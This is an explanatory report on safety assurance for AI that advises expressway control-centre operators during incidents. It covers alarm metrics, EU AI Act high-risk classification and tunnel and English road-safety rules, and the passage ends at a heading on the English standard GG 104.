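# Safety assurance for AI that advises operators on expressway incidents

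## How a highway control centre handles an incident and where AI advises

A highway control centre is the room from which a road operator (the company or authority that runs the road) watches its network, sets electronic signs and signals, and coordinates the response to incidents. The people on duty are called operators. Some now use AI that detects incidents from camera, radar or traffic data, and newer systems also recommend actions such as closing a lane, lowering a speed limit, sending the fire service or diverting traffic. Such a system is decision support as long as the operator takes the action. It can still cause harm if an operator follows a wrong recommendation or fails to look for an incident that the system has missed. Safety assurance means showing that the system is good enough for operators to rely on.

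*User Needs and Requirements for Incident Detection Systems* (Adesiyun, Baan and colleagues, 2012) defines an incident as any non-recurring event that reduces a road's capacity or abnormally raises demand for it. Most incidents are minor. Of the 141,674 incidents in its table of Highways Agency records from August 2010 to December 2011, 41% were breakdowns and 29% were debris. On average, a breakdown affected the live carriageway for 27 minutes and a fatal collision for about six and a half hours. The whole network had only 238 fatal collisions in those 17 months, so any one operator gets little practice at handling the worst incidents.

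National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major A-roads, has seven regional control centres. Their operators dispatch traffic officers, set signs and signals, and deal with the emergency services and recovery firms, according to National Highways' *Our frontline services*. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes Italian operators who train on long manual procedures that often do not fit the incident they are handling. The manual of the motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia runs to 600 pages. Operators fall back on experience, and similar incidents get different treatment. The researchers argue for machine advice because of this inconsistency and the strain of long shifts.

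### One incident, from detection to reopening

In an invented case, a lorry carrying flammable liquid loses power at 02:10 and stops in lane 1, the left-hand lane, of an English motorway with no hard shoulder. The road is dark and traffic is light. One kilometre ahead, the carriageway enters a tunnel with a separate tube for each direction.

Road authorities divide incident handling into stages differently. Highways England's *Strategic Road responders Agreement* (2023) sets out four phases for the English road operator and emergency services, while the California guidelines reviewed in Rindt's *Situational Awareness for Transportation Management* (2018) have six. The order of events is much the same, and in practice the stages overlap.

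A control centre usually learns of an incident from one of the sources listed in *Smart Motorways National Operating Agreement* (Wickenden and Bridger, 2017): calls from the public, roadside telephones, police and traffic officer patrols, and technology in the control centre. The agreement adds that on motorways without a hard shoulder an incident can go unnoticed for longer when traffic is light. Wire loops in the road surface detect a stopped vehicle only through the queue behind it, as Adesiyun and colleagues explain, and in light traffic there may be no queue. Radar and video systems detect the vehicle itself, and video does so within a few seconds of its stopping. Researchers for CEDR, the Conference of European Directors of Roads, found that operators without such equipment have to look for the incident after someone outside the control centre reports it.

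The operator verifies the incident, usually by camera, confirming the carriageway, lane and nearest marker post, then the type of vehicle and any visible hazard. If the location is not quickly clear, the English procedure is to set a 50 mph limit along the whole stretch between junctions, display a word such as "Obstruction", and keep searching. A camera may show a tanker but not its contents. The College of Policing's *Management of incidents* (2013) advises police to treat every unknown load as hazardous until someone establishes that it is safe.

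Next the operator needs a response plan, the set of actions for this incident. For an ordinary breakdown, that would mean closing lane 1, sending traffic officers and calling a recovery truck. With flammable liquid involved, police officers should close the carriageway and set up a cordon if they suspect a leak. The cordon may include the opposite carriageway, where stopping traffic beside the lorry could cause a queue back into the tunnel it has just left. According to Adesiyun and colleagues, a traffic jam grows at 5 to 6 metres per second. At that rate, the queue would reach the tunnel mouth in about three minutes, and vehicles would then be standing inside. The queue would take longer to reach the tunnel in light night traffic, but a sound plan stops the opposite traffic before it enters the tunnel at the far end.

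The operator cannot carry out all of this alone. By default the road operator leads. The police lead where there is death, injury, suspected crime or a threat to public safety, and the fire service deals with fire, rescue and hazardous loads. A road policing officer can take the first decision to close a motorway fully, and should then tell a supervisor and the control centre or highway authority as early as possible so that they can review it. The legal powers also differ:

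- Police can close a road for up to seven days under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and can pass that power to others.
- Traffic officers can stop and direct traffic under the Traffic Management Act 2004.
- Fire service employees can close a road at a collision or fire when they reasonably believe it necessary to protect life or property.

An operator who accepts an AI recommendation to close both carriageways may still have to persuade a police officer over the phone. The English regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has recommended that the road operator coordinate better with the police so that both sides understand their roles better.

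The operator controls signs and lane closures directly. Signs show words and pictograms, while signals show speed limits and which lanes are open, with a red X marking a closed lane. The operator closes lane 1 well upstream of the lorry, if necessary from the previous junction, to give emergency vehicles a clear route. Drivers also need early warning. In virtual reality trials for CEDR, participants tended to find a warning 700 m or less before a stopped vehicle too late. A car at 70 mph covers 700 m in about 22 seconds.

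Highways England's *Operational requirements for incident management* (2020) allows operators to set lane closure signals on information from a "trusted source" without further checks. The trusted sources are traffic officers, police officers, fire service staff and maintenance contractors. A detector's alarm does not count as a trusted source, however accurate the detector is.

Dispatch follows, and each service decides what to send. Few services have an electronic link to the control centre, so the operator may spend these minutes phoning them one by one. For the lorry, the useful facts are the load, the access lane and the wind direction, because crews should approach a dangerous load from upwind and, if possible, uphill.

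Recovery crews start clearing the road once traffic officers or police have made the scene safe. A heavy lorry takes longer to clear than a car because nobody can push it aside. If the police led the response, they hand the scene back to the road operator as soon as practicable. According to Atkins' *Task 474 Incident Timeline Mapping Phase 1* (2018), Highways England's target was to clear incidents from live lanes within 60 minutes. Before damaged carriageway reopens, a competent person has to assess it and record the decision in the incident log. The operator then removes the closures and watches traffic return.

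### Why minutes matter

The first danger is that someone drives into the lorry. Collisions between a moving and a stopped vehicle in a live lane are rare, but National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles*, a reply to a newspaper article, acknowledges that they are more likely on motorways without a permanent hard shoulder. Collisions between moving vehicles are less likely on those motorways. If 600 vehicles an hour use the carriageway at 02:10, then for every minute without a warning, ten vehicles come up behind the lorry.

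Later crashes are the second danger. Rindt cites a 2009 estimate that the likelihood of a secondary crash rises by roughly 2.8% for each minute that the first incident remains a hazard, or about 30% over ten minutes. That is an average, and the risk could well be higher for an unlit tanker on a dark road. Delay also grows at least in proportion to the time operators take to verify the incident, because they cannot organise a response until they know what has happened.

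Operators have even less time to respond in tunnels. After the Mont Blanc Tunnel fire and others like it, European road authorities came to expect tunnel incidents to be detected in under a minute. The World Road Association (PIARC) paper *Video Automatic Incident Detection (VAID)* describes how operators use the time gained to confirm the incident, choose the ventilation setting, close the tunnel, warn drivers and call the emergency services.

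### Alarms, estimates and recommended plans

AI output in a control centre is of three kinds, which differ in what the operator does with them.

An alarm signals that something has happened at a particular place, and the operator checks it. If a working camera is nearby, the check takes seconds and usually shows whether the alarm was correct.

An estimate is a figure for something the operator cannot yet observe, such as how long the lane will stay blocked or how far back the queue will reach. The operator uses it to plan the response. An estimate of three hours for the lorry would justify a signed diversion, but 15 minutes would not. No camera can confirm the figure at the time, so a bad estimate can be detected only after the operator has used it. Cercola and colleagues' prototype estimates the time to resolve each incident and the probability of a further event.

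A recommended response plan is a set of actions that the operator approves, changes or rejects. The Italian prototype also produces these plans, each a sequence of steps such as calling the police and closing a lane. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) surveys systems built on language models, which send a proposed response to an incident commander for explicit approval. Plans are the hardest output to check because, even after the incident, nobody observes what a different plan would have done.

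The system can also get one kind of advice right and another wrong. For example, it might correctly raise an alarm for the lorry but then recommend closing the opposite carriageway beside it. An operator who sees the lorry on camera where the alarm placed it may trust the plan more as a result, even though the camera view does not show the queue that the closure would cause in the tunnel.

### Where advice becomes automatic action

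Some alarms change road signs automatically, before an operator has checked them. Adesiyun and colleagues describe a Dutch system that does this. When traffic speed at a loop falls below 35 km/h, the system sets a 50 km/h limit there, a flashing 50 on the sign about 500 m upstream, and a flashing 70 about 1,000 m upstream. English motorways have a similar system to protect the back of a queue. Stopped vehicle detection (SVD), the radar system on English motorways without a hard shoulder, also sets signs automatically. It finds more than 2,000 vehicles a month stopped in live lanes, according to National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology*. The Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Smart motorways stocktake second year progress report 2022* (2022) records that the automatic message on 13 motorway sections was "report of obstruction". This wording is appropriate because no operator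 has yet confirmed the obstruction.

This helps the lorry because the warning goes up at once. The operator then decides whether to cancel a warning already on display, instead of whether to issue one. If an operator checks first, a false alarm wastes the operator's time, but if the sign comes on automatically, drivers slow down for nothing, and after enough false warnings they may stop slowing down. Closing a lane or tunnel on an alarm alone would do much more harm if the alarm were false. The label "decision support" is therefore not enough to establish how safe a system is, and each output needs to be assessed for what happens if no operator intervenes.

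### Four measures of an alarm

Four measures describe how well a system raises alarms. The counts below are invented and cover one month on a road with 50 cameras. Each incident sets off at most one alarm.

| | Vehicle really stopped | No stopped vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| No alarm | 10 | no natural count | |
| Total | 100 | | |

The detection rate is the share of real incidents for which the system raises an alarm: 90 out of 100, or 90%.

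The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that correspond to no real incident, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Operators experience this rate directly, as how often they check an alarm and find nothing.

The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of exposure. Fifty cameras running for 30 days give 1,500 camera-days, so 60 false alarms in that time is a rate of 0.04 per camera per day, or two a day for the whole control centre. Exposure can also mean the number of decisions the software makes. If it makes one a minute for each camera, it makes 2.16 million in the month, and the same 60 false alarms give a rate of about 0.003%. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure for a system in which two in five alarms are false.

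For this reason, published figures need careful reading. Adesiyun and colleagues list five definitions of "false alarm rate". Three are percentages, and under those the system in the table would have a rate of 60%, 40% or 67%. Rindt also reports a warning that a method that runs every few seconds has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that runs every minute.

Time to detect is the time from the start of the incident to the alarm. If the lorry's wheels stop at 02:10:00 and the alarm sounds at 02:10:20, the time to detect is 20 seconds. The ten missed vehicles triggered no alarm, so any average time to detect excludes them, and a system can look fast partly because it misses the difficult cases.

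A system that waits longer before raising an alarm will give fewer false alarms about brief halts, but it will also report real breakdowns later. According to Rindt, older methods based on traffic sensors took six to eight minutes to detect an incident once engineers had tuned them for few false alarms, and other channels, such as phone calls, did better.

### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The requirement has to be specific enough that evidence could show the system doesn't meet it. For example, "The system detects stopped vehicles reliably" is too vague, but it could be replaced with "The system raises an alarm within 20 seconds for at least 90% of vehicles that stop in a live lane, by night as well as by day." The numbers here are again invented and would need to be justified.

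Test results justify confidence only if they fit the requirement. The apparent pass in the table, 90 detections out of 100, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If 95 of the 100 vehicles were cars in daylight, the result is also weak evidence that the system would detect a dark tanker at 02:10.

A recommended plan needs its own requirement, for instance that the system never recommends a closure that would leave traffic standing in the tunnel. The 90% detection rate is not evidence that the system meets this requirement.

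## When EU law treats the system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main safety duties only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. If a control centre's system is high-risk, its provider must manage risks, test and document the system, and monitor it in service. If it is not, assurance depends on contracts and road safety rules. The provider is the body that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. Here, the deployer is normally the road operator.

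The Act does not reach an English control centre. Suppose, then, that the lorry with the flammable load stops on a motorway in an EU country, again one kilometre short of a tunnel. A supplier could have sold the road operator any of four products:

- a dashboard that displays speeds and flows and forecasts queues
- an alarm that reports a stopped vehicle
- a planner that recommends which carriageways to close, and where
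- an automatic system that closes them without waiting for an operator

### The test in the Act

The product must first be an AI system. Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover the Dutch system that lowers speed limits automatically when traffic slows, but it does cover a camera system that has learned to recognise stopped vehicles.

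An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Roadside radar is a regulated product because it is radio equipment, but a new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. Control centres will therefore mostly be concerned with Article 6(2), which applies to the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI that the provider intends as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or certain utilities.

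Article 3(14) defines a safety component by two tests, and meeting either is enough. Under the function test, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Under the failure test, it qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose. The provider decides what the system is for, so it largely controls the result of the function test, but it has less control over what happens when the system goes wrong. The European Commission, which drafts guidance on the Act, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

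*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended these provisions. Legislators were concerned that the old definition made too many systems high-risk, so they spelled out what a safety function is and added Article 6(1a), which excludes systems serving only convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the European intelligent transport association ERTICO, welcomes the result as more proportionate. The narrowing is modest for control centres because Article 6(1b) keeps the failure test, under which AI whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify" as a safety component despite the exclusion.

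Recital 55 describes safety components in the infrastructure category as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure or the health and safety of persons and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The stated concern is harm to life and health "at large scale" and serious disruption. One of the recital's examples is a system for monitoring water pressure, which measures and warns, so the category is not limited to AI that acts by itself.

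### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these provisions in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports other new guidance under the Act on 24 November but no final classification guidelines, so the May draft is still the version to use.

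For infrastructure, the draft is narrower than the Act. The European Commission asks whether the AI "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure" and in that way reduces a risk of injury or physical damage. It recognises six safety functions:

1. Detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage.
2. Detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect could directly endanger the infrastructure and people.
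3. Preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour.
4. Controlling or limiting harm, for example by adjusting how the infrastructure operates.
5. Mitigating the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. Controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise fall outside.

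Physical integrity is hard to apply to a motorway. The lorry in lane 1 endangers drivers without damaging the road. The Commission's examples of safety components go beyond preventing structural damage, and include AI that adjusts traffic lights and a traffic control system that prevents head-on collisions. If only structural damage counted, an alarm for stopped vehicles would qualify in few situations other than a fire in a tunnel or under a bridge. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Drivers cause most collisions, so reading this exclusion literally would empty the road category. The traffic-light example suggests that the Commission does not intend a literal reading.

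The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm, but it does not say how good the backup must be. For the lorry, the possible backups are operators watching cameras, calls from drivers, and loops in the road. In light traffic the loops may miss the lorry, and the first call may come after the first collision. A supplier that relies on these backups to keep its alarm out of the high-risk class should be able to show how quickly they work on that road.

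The Commission also reads point 2 as covering AI only if the user is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. For roads, the candidates are operators of intelligent transport systems and road authorities responsible for traffic management control, but not public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. The same software on the same kind of road could therefore be high-risk when a national motorway authority uses it but not when a regional one does.

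A supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, since their status can be confidential. The Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical entity can require compliance in its tender without revealing its status.

### Exemptions and specific recommendations

Even if a system falls within Annex III, the provider can exempt it under Article 6(3) by showing that it does one of four limited things. With invented control-centre examples, these are:

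- performing a narrow procedural task, such as filing camera clips by marker post
- improving the result of a completed human activity, such as checking a finished incident log for contradictions
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as comparing last year's closures with the manual, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review
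- performing a preparatory task for an assessment, such as finding the page of the manual on flammable loads

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly, and the planner does not meet them. General information that supports an operator's assessment can be preparatory, but if the provider intends the system to give a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission considers its role decisive. A system that only retrieves the right page of the manual could therefore qualify, but not one that uses the page to recommend closing both carriageways.

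The alarm may not qualify for the exemptions either. "Stopped lorry, lane 1" is arguably an evaluation of the case, and if the system also ranks alarms by urgency, it does more than a narrow procedural task. A tool that checks the operator's finished plan is more likely to qualify, provided it only flags errors and doesn't propose a substantially different plan.

A system can still be high-risk if the operator makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, and a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by requiring it. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once the system is high-risk. The supplier also cannot avoid these duties by splitting the product into a search tool and a planner that are harmless separately. If the modules together influence the decision, the Commission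 assesses them as one system.

### Classifying the four products

The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives worked examples for roads and utilities. The table compares each product with the closest examples and then applies the failure test directly. It assumes that the road operator is a critical entity. The classifications are inferences because the Commission has not published an example about motorway incidents.

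| Product | Closest examples | High-risk under the draft? | Does failure endanger people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Traffic flow analytics: out | No | Usually not |
| Alarm | Grid warning tool: out. Fire alarm control: in | Unclear, depends on other safeguards | Yes, where operators rely on it |
| Planner | Grid anomaly detection supporting shutdown decisions: in | Probably | Yes |
| Automatic closure | Traffic-light adjustment: in | Yes | Yes |

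The dashboard is the easiest to exclude from the high-risk category. The Commission excludes a traffic flow platform because it does not directly trigger safety-relevant changes in traffic management, and because traffic systems can function without it. The supplier could still lose this exclusion through its marketing, since a system's intended purpose includes what the provider writes in sales materials. If the supplier advertises that the dashboard warns operators of dangerous queues, it is describing a system closer to the alarm. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not preserve the exclusion if the rest of the material promotes the safety use.

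The closest match to the lorry alarm is a tool that warns an electricity control centre of a coming outage. In its draft, the European Commission puts this tool out of scope because it is one precaution among several, the grid can operate safely without it, it leaves any action to the operator, and a false warning causes no outage. Most of these reasons could also apply to the lorry alarm, but the last covers only false alarms, and a missed lorry is the more dangerous failure. In the draft's general discussion of safety components, the Commission counts false negatives as malfunctions.

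Among the other examples, a patrol robot in a heating plant is not high-risk, partly because it can only detect problems, although detection is the first of the six safety functions. But fire alarm control in a data centre is high-risk. The most workable distinction is probably whether something else would catch the danger in time. On that basis, an alarm for an unlit motorway with no hard shoulder is closer to the fire alarm, while one for a busy road under constant camera watch is closer to the grid tool.

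The planner is harder to classify because the Commission treats two similar electricity systems differently. Both detect anomalies in grid data and leave the decision to a person. The in-scope system supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. An operator checks the anomalies found by the other system, which the Commission excludes because it merely enriches the decision. The visible difference is that the Commission names the critical decisions the in-scope system supports. Closing a motorway is the road equivalent of a shutdown, and a badly placed closure could leave traffic standing in the tunnel, so the planner belongs with the in-scope example.

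Automatic closure is the clearest high-risk case. It changes traffic management directly, as the traffic-light system does, and resembles the safe stop that the Commission gives as an example of mitigation.

Some response systems could also be high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority. This probably includes a planner that ranks which incident should get the next ambulance, but not one that only prompts the operator to phone the fire service, since the fire service still decides what to send. Point 5(d) has no condition about critical infrastructure, so the road operator's status would not matter.

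### Whether the narrow reading is right

One argument for the Commission's reading is that the Act reserves its heavy duties for a short list of uses. Recital 55 refers to direct protection and to large-scale harm, and an ordinary breakdown rarely causes harm on that scale. A more practical argument is that if an additional alarm fails, the control centre is no worse off than before it bought the alarm, and heavy duties could discourage road operators from adding one. The critical-entity condition is supported by the heading of point 2, "Critical infrastructure", because the Act takes its definition of that term from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Using the directive's list of organisations also gives a definite boundary.

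The Act's wording gives stronger support to the case against the draft's reading. Article 3(14) contains both tests, and the European Commission describes them as alternatives when it discusses regulated products. But the infrastructure part of its draft requires a system to perform one of the six functions, which excludes a system that meets only the failure test. Seven weeks after the draft came out, legislators adopted Article 6(1b), which applies throughout the Act. A non-binding guideline cannot remove a test that the legislation keeps. The draft also focuses on the infrastructure's physical integrity, whereas recital 55 includes protecting people's health and safety as an alternative.

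The Commission's examples weaken its reading further. The Commission excludes the traffic flow platform partly because traffic can function without it, but recital 55 describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without. AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is in scope even though the bridge can be managed without it, and the Commission compares this AI to an emergency button. A real-time translation tool for transport staff and drivers is also in scope, although it only conveys information.

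At first, a failed alarm leaves the control centre no worse off than before it was installed. But once operators trust the alarm, they may look at the cameras less, and managers may cut the number of people watching. A missed lorry could then go unnoticed for longer than it would have without the alarm. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, reflects the failure test in describing high-risk infrastructure AI as safety components whose failure could put life and health at risk.

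The critical-entity condition can also be challenged. The directive defines critical infrastructure as an asset or system that is necessary for an essential service, and a road can meet that definition even if a member state has not designated its operator as a critical entity. Providers also have to classify a system before they put it on the market, which is difficult if the classification depends on a customer's confidential status. Still, the Act borrows the directive's definition, and a court could accept that the two laws should cover the same organisations.

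On balance, a supplier should treat three functions as high-risk: the planner, automatic closure, and an alarm that is the main way of finding stopped vehicles. The critical-entity condition is a weak reason to plan otherwise, because the supplier may later sell to a critical entity or the Court of Justice may reject the condition.

### What high-risk classification requires

The provider has to do the following before the system goes into service, and keep it up to date afterwards:

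- run a risk management process over the system's whole life, and use training and test data that suit the intended purpose
- write technical documentation and instructions for use, and design the system to log events automatically
- design it for human oversight and for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- operate a quality management system, correct faults, monitor the system in service and report serious incidents

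The road operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the road operator controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. As an employer, it must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

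A road operator can also become the provider. The European Commission points out that this happens when someone changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The provider's duties would pass to the road operator if it bought the dashboard and had its own engineers extend it to recommend closures, or if it connected a general-purpose language model to its camera feeds and asked for response plans. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then share documentation and known limitations and provide technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

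Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems under point 2, Article 43(2) requires the provider to carry out this assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them and documented them in the original assessment.

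A CE mark on the planner therefore shows that its supplier has judged it compliant. The supplier also has few official standards to judge it against. A system that complies with a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard so far, on quality management. No harmonised standard yet sets a minimum detection rate for alarms. A road operator that wants an independent check has to require one in the contract.

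Registration depends on the grounds for the provider's classification. High-risk systems under point 2 of Annex III go on a national register, whereas most others in Annex III go in an EU database. A provider that exempts its system under Article 6(3) must document the assessment and register the system in the EU database. The European Union shortened the required entry in 2026 but kept the duty. A provider that decides its alarm is not a safety component does not have to document the assessment or register the system, because the alarm then falls outside Annex III. The most disputed classification can therefore leave no official record, so a road operator should ask for the supplier's reasoning in writing.

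Many public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 exempts systems under point 2, so the road operator would not need this assessment for the planner. The operator would need one if the planner also fell under point 5(d). Data protection law may require a separate assessment of the cameras.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives the 2028 date for the new provisions on safety components. For Annex III systems, however, the European Union sets the 2027 date for the whole group of articles that contains Article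 6, so control centres should plan for December 2027.

Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. A new detection model could well count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last for a road operator that expects regular upgrades.

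Systems intended for public authorities have a further deadline, by which they must comply even if their design never changes. The European Commission gave this deadline as 2 August 2030 in the May draft. At that time, the cut-off date for existing systems was 2 August 2026. Both dates come from Article 111(2) as it stood before the July amendment, so a road authority with an older system should check them against the current text.

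## Road safety rules in Europe, Britain, the United States and China

A control centre has to follow road law whether or not the AI Act classes its system as high-risk. This law determines which European tunnels need automatic detection, how quickly a US state must publish news of a blocked lane, and who may close an expressway in China. Most of it is older than today's AI and does not mention AI. For each rule, a road operator needs to know who wrote it, whether it is binding, whether it contains a number that a test could check, and who checks compliance.

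### European tunnels

EU road law is most specific about tunnels. *Directive 2004/54/EC* (2004) applies to tunnels longer than 500 metres on the trans-European road network, the EU's designated main routes. It binds the member states, which had until April 2006 to write it into national law and may set stricter rules. A road operator therefore follows the national version.

The EU directive on tunnel safety requires a control centre for tunnels that are longer than 3,000 metres and carry more than 2,000 vehicles per lane on an average day. Every tunnel with a control centre must have video monitoring and equipment that automatically detects incidents (such as a stopped vehicle), fires or both. The directive sets no minimum detection rate, maximum detection time or limit on false alarms. As worded, it would arguably allow a system that detected only half of all stopped vehicles, or one that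 detected only fires. The expectation that operators learn of a tunnel incident in under a minute comes from operating practice rather than the directive.

The directive also restricts what a response plan may contain. In a serious incident, the operator must immediately close all the "appropriate" tubes and let unaffected vehicles leave quickly. If the lorry with the flammable load had stopped inside the tunnel, following a planner's recommendation to keep its tube open to avoid a long diversion would probably break the law. The rule is less clear when the lorry is a kilometre outside, because the directive does not define "appropriate" or cover incidents near a tunnel.

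Where a tunnel requires a control centre, a single centre must have full control of the tunnel at any time. If the motorway and the tunnel have separate control centres, the motorway's planner can only recommend that the motorway operator ask the tunnel operator for a closure.

Four parties share responsibility for safety:

- The tunnel manager, normally the road operator, keeps the safety documentation up to date and reports significant incidents within a month.
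- The safety officer checks training and maintenance, helps to evaluate incidents, and gives an opinion on changes. This person may work for the tunnel but takes no instructions from an employer on tunnel safety.
- The inspection entity, which must be functionally independent of the tunnel manager, inspects the tunnel at least every six years.
- The administrative authority, a public body, authorises the tunnel to open and can restrict or suspend its operation.

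A tunnel manager who wants to introduce AI has to involve some of these people beforehand. A substantial modification to equipment or operation needs a new authorisation if it might significantly alter any part of the safety documentation. For any other change in operation, the manager must inform the safety officer, who examines the consequences and gives an opinion. An AI planner could well count as a substantial modification because the emergency response plan is part of the safety documentation, but a better detection model for an existing alarm probably would not.

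To use AI in place of equipment that the directive prescribes, the tunnel manager needs a derogation, which is formal permission to depart from the rules. The manager must document that the new equipment protects people at least as well as the prescribed equipment. The member state then sends the request to the European Commission with the inspection entity's opinion, and the derogation takes effect if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months. A road operator that adds AI but keeps the prescribed equipment does not need a derogation.

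The directive requires a risk analysis for tunnels with special characteristics, such as unusual geometry or heavy lorry traffic, and also before anyone sets or changes the rules on dangerous goods. A body independent of the tunnel manager must carry it out, using a method set at national level. The directive names only physical factors: traffic, length, geometry and the number of heavy vehicles. An analysis could cover all of them without considering what happens if a detector misses a lorry or a planner recommends the wrong closure, so the road operator should ask for the analysis to include those failures.

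Tunnel staff and emergency services must hold a full-scale exercise at least every four years, with partial exercises or simulations in the years between. These exercises could also test how operators use AI advice under realistic conditions. Inspections can be up to six years apart, which is too long for software that a supplier updates several times a year.

None of these provisions requires automatic detection on the open motorway, where the lorry has stopped.

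### The English road operator and its monitor

On England's open motorways, the main requirements apply to National Highways, the company that runs them, which was called Highways England in 2015. The *Infrastructure Act 2015* (2015) requires ORR to monitor how the company carries out its functions and lets ORR demand information. Under Part 1 of the Act, *Strategic highways companies*, the transport secretary can give the company directions, which it must follow, and guidance, which it must take into account. Its licence, the Department for Transport's *Objectives and conditions for Highways England* (2015), is a standing set of such directions and guidance. The company must also comply with a road investment strategy that the government sets for several years at a time.

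The current strategy, the Department for Transport's *Road Investment Strategy 3* (2026), runs from 2026 to 2031. One of its numerical targets requires National Highways to clear 88% of motorway incidents within an hour. The previous target was 86%, and the company achieved 89.3% in the year to March 2026, according to ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* (2026). National Highways attributes this result to better incident detection technology and improved patrols.

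The clearance target measures the whole response, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the advice an operator received. It allows 12% of incidents to take longer than an hour. The lorry with the flammable load would probably be one of them, and the clearance figure would be the same whether the planner had handled it well or badly. A planner designed to meet the target might also favour reopening a lane early.

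The strategy also introduces a target for the share of time that roadside technology works on motorways without a hard shoulder. This target matters more directly for AI, because AI that relies on cameras cannot detect incidents when the cameras are broken. Across the whole network, roadside technology was available 90.5% of the time at the end of March 2026, against the company's internal target of 95%. ORR blames incomplete equipment records and years of underinvestment. ORR's *Safety improvements plateau on England's Strategic Road Network* (2026) reports that the programme to replace cameras, signs and signals on motorways without a hard shoulder is more than a year late. Separate national targets apply to stopped vehicle detection.

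The government expects more automatic detection. Highways Magazine reports that the new strategy cites upgrading CCTV cameras to detect incidents as one way to increase public confidence in these motorways.

If National Highways breaches the strategy or its directions, ORR can fine it or order it to put the breach right, under the enforcement section of *Strategic highways companies*. These powers concern the company's performance and do not make ORR responsible for approving control-centre software. ORR regulates safety on Britain's railways, but on the roads its role is to monitor National Highways.

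ORR also learns about much of that performance from the company's own figures. In *ORR's approach to holding National Highways to account*, Larkinson (2026), ORR's chief executive, acknowledges that ORR relies on "National Highways' own reporting and assurance" and cannot examine everything in detail. Larkinson plans to concentrate on the main performance indicators, capital commitments and efficiency. This reliance has already caused a problem. In a 2024 investigation, ORR found that National Highways had breached its licence by failing to provide adequate data and information. The company has since carried out an improvement plan, and ORR can still commission independent checks of licence compliance.

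According to UKRN, the network of UK regulators, ORR does not regulate or assure National Highways' contracts with private firms to deliver works, although it may investigate if it sees a systemic problem. ORR would therefore notice a poor planner mainly through missed targets, a serious incident or a pattern of failures. Until then, the main check is National Highways' own safety process.

### GG 104, the English standard for safety risk

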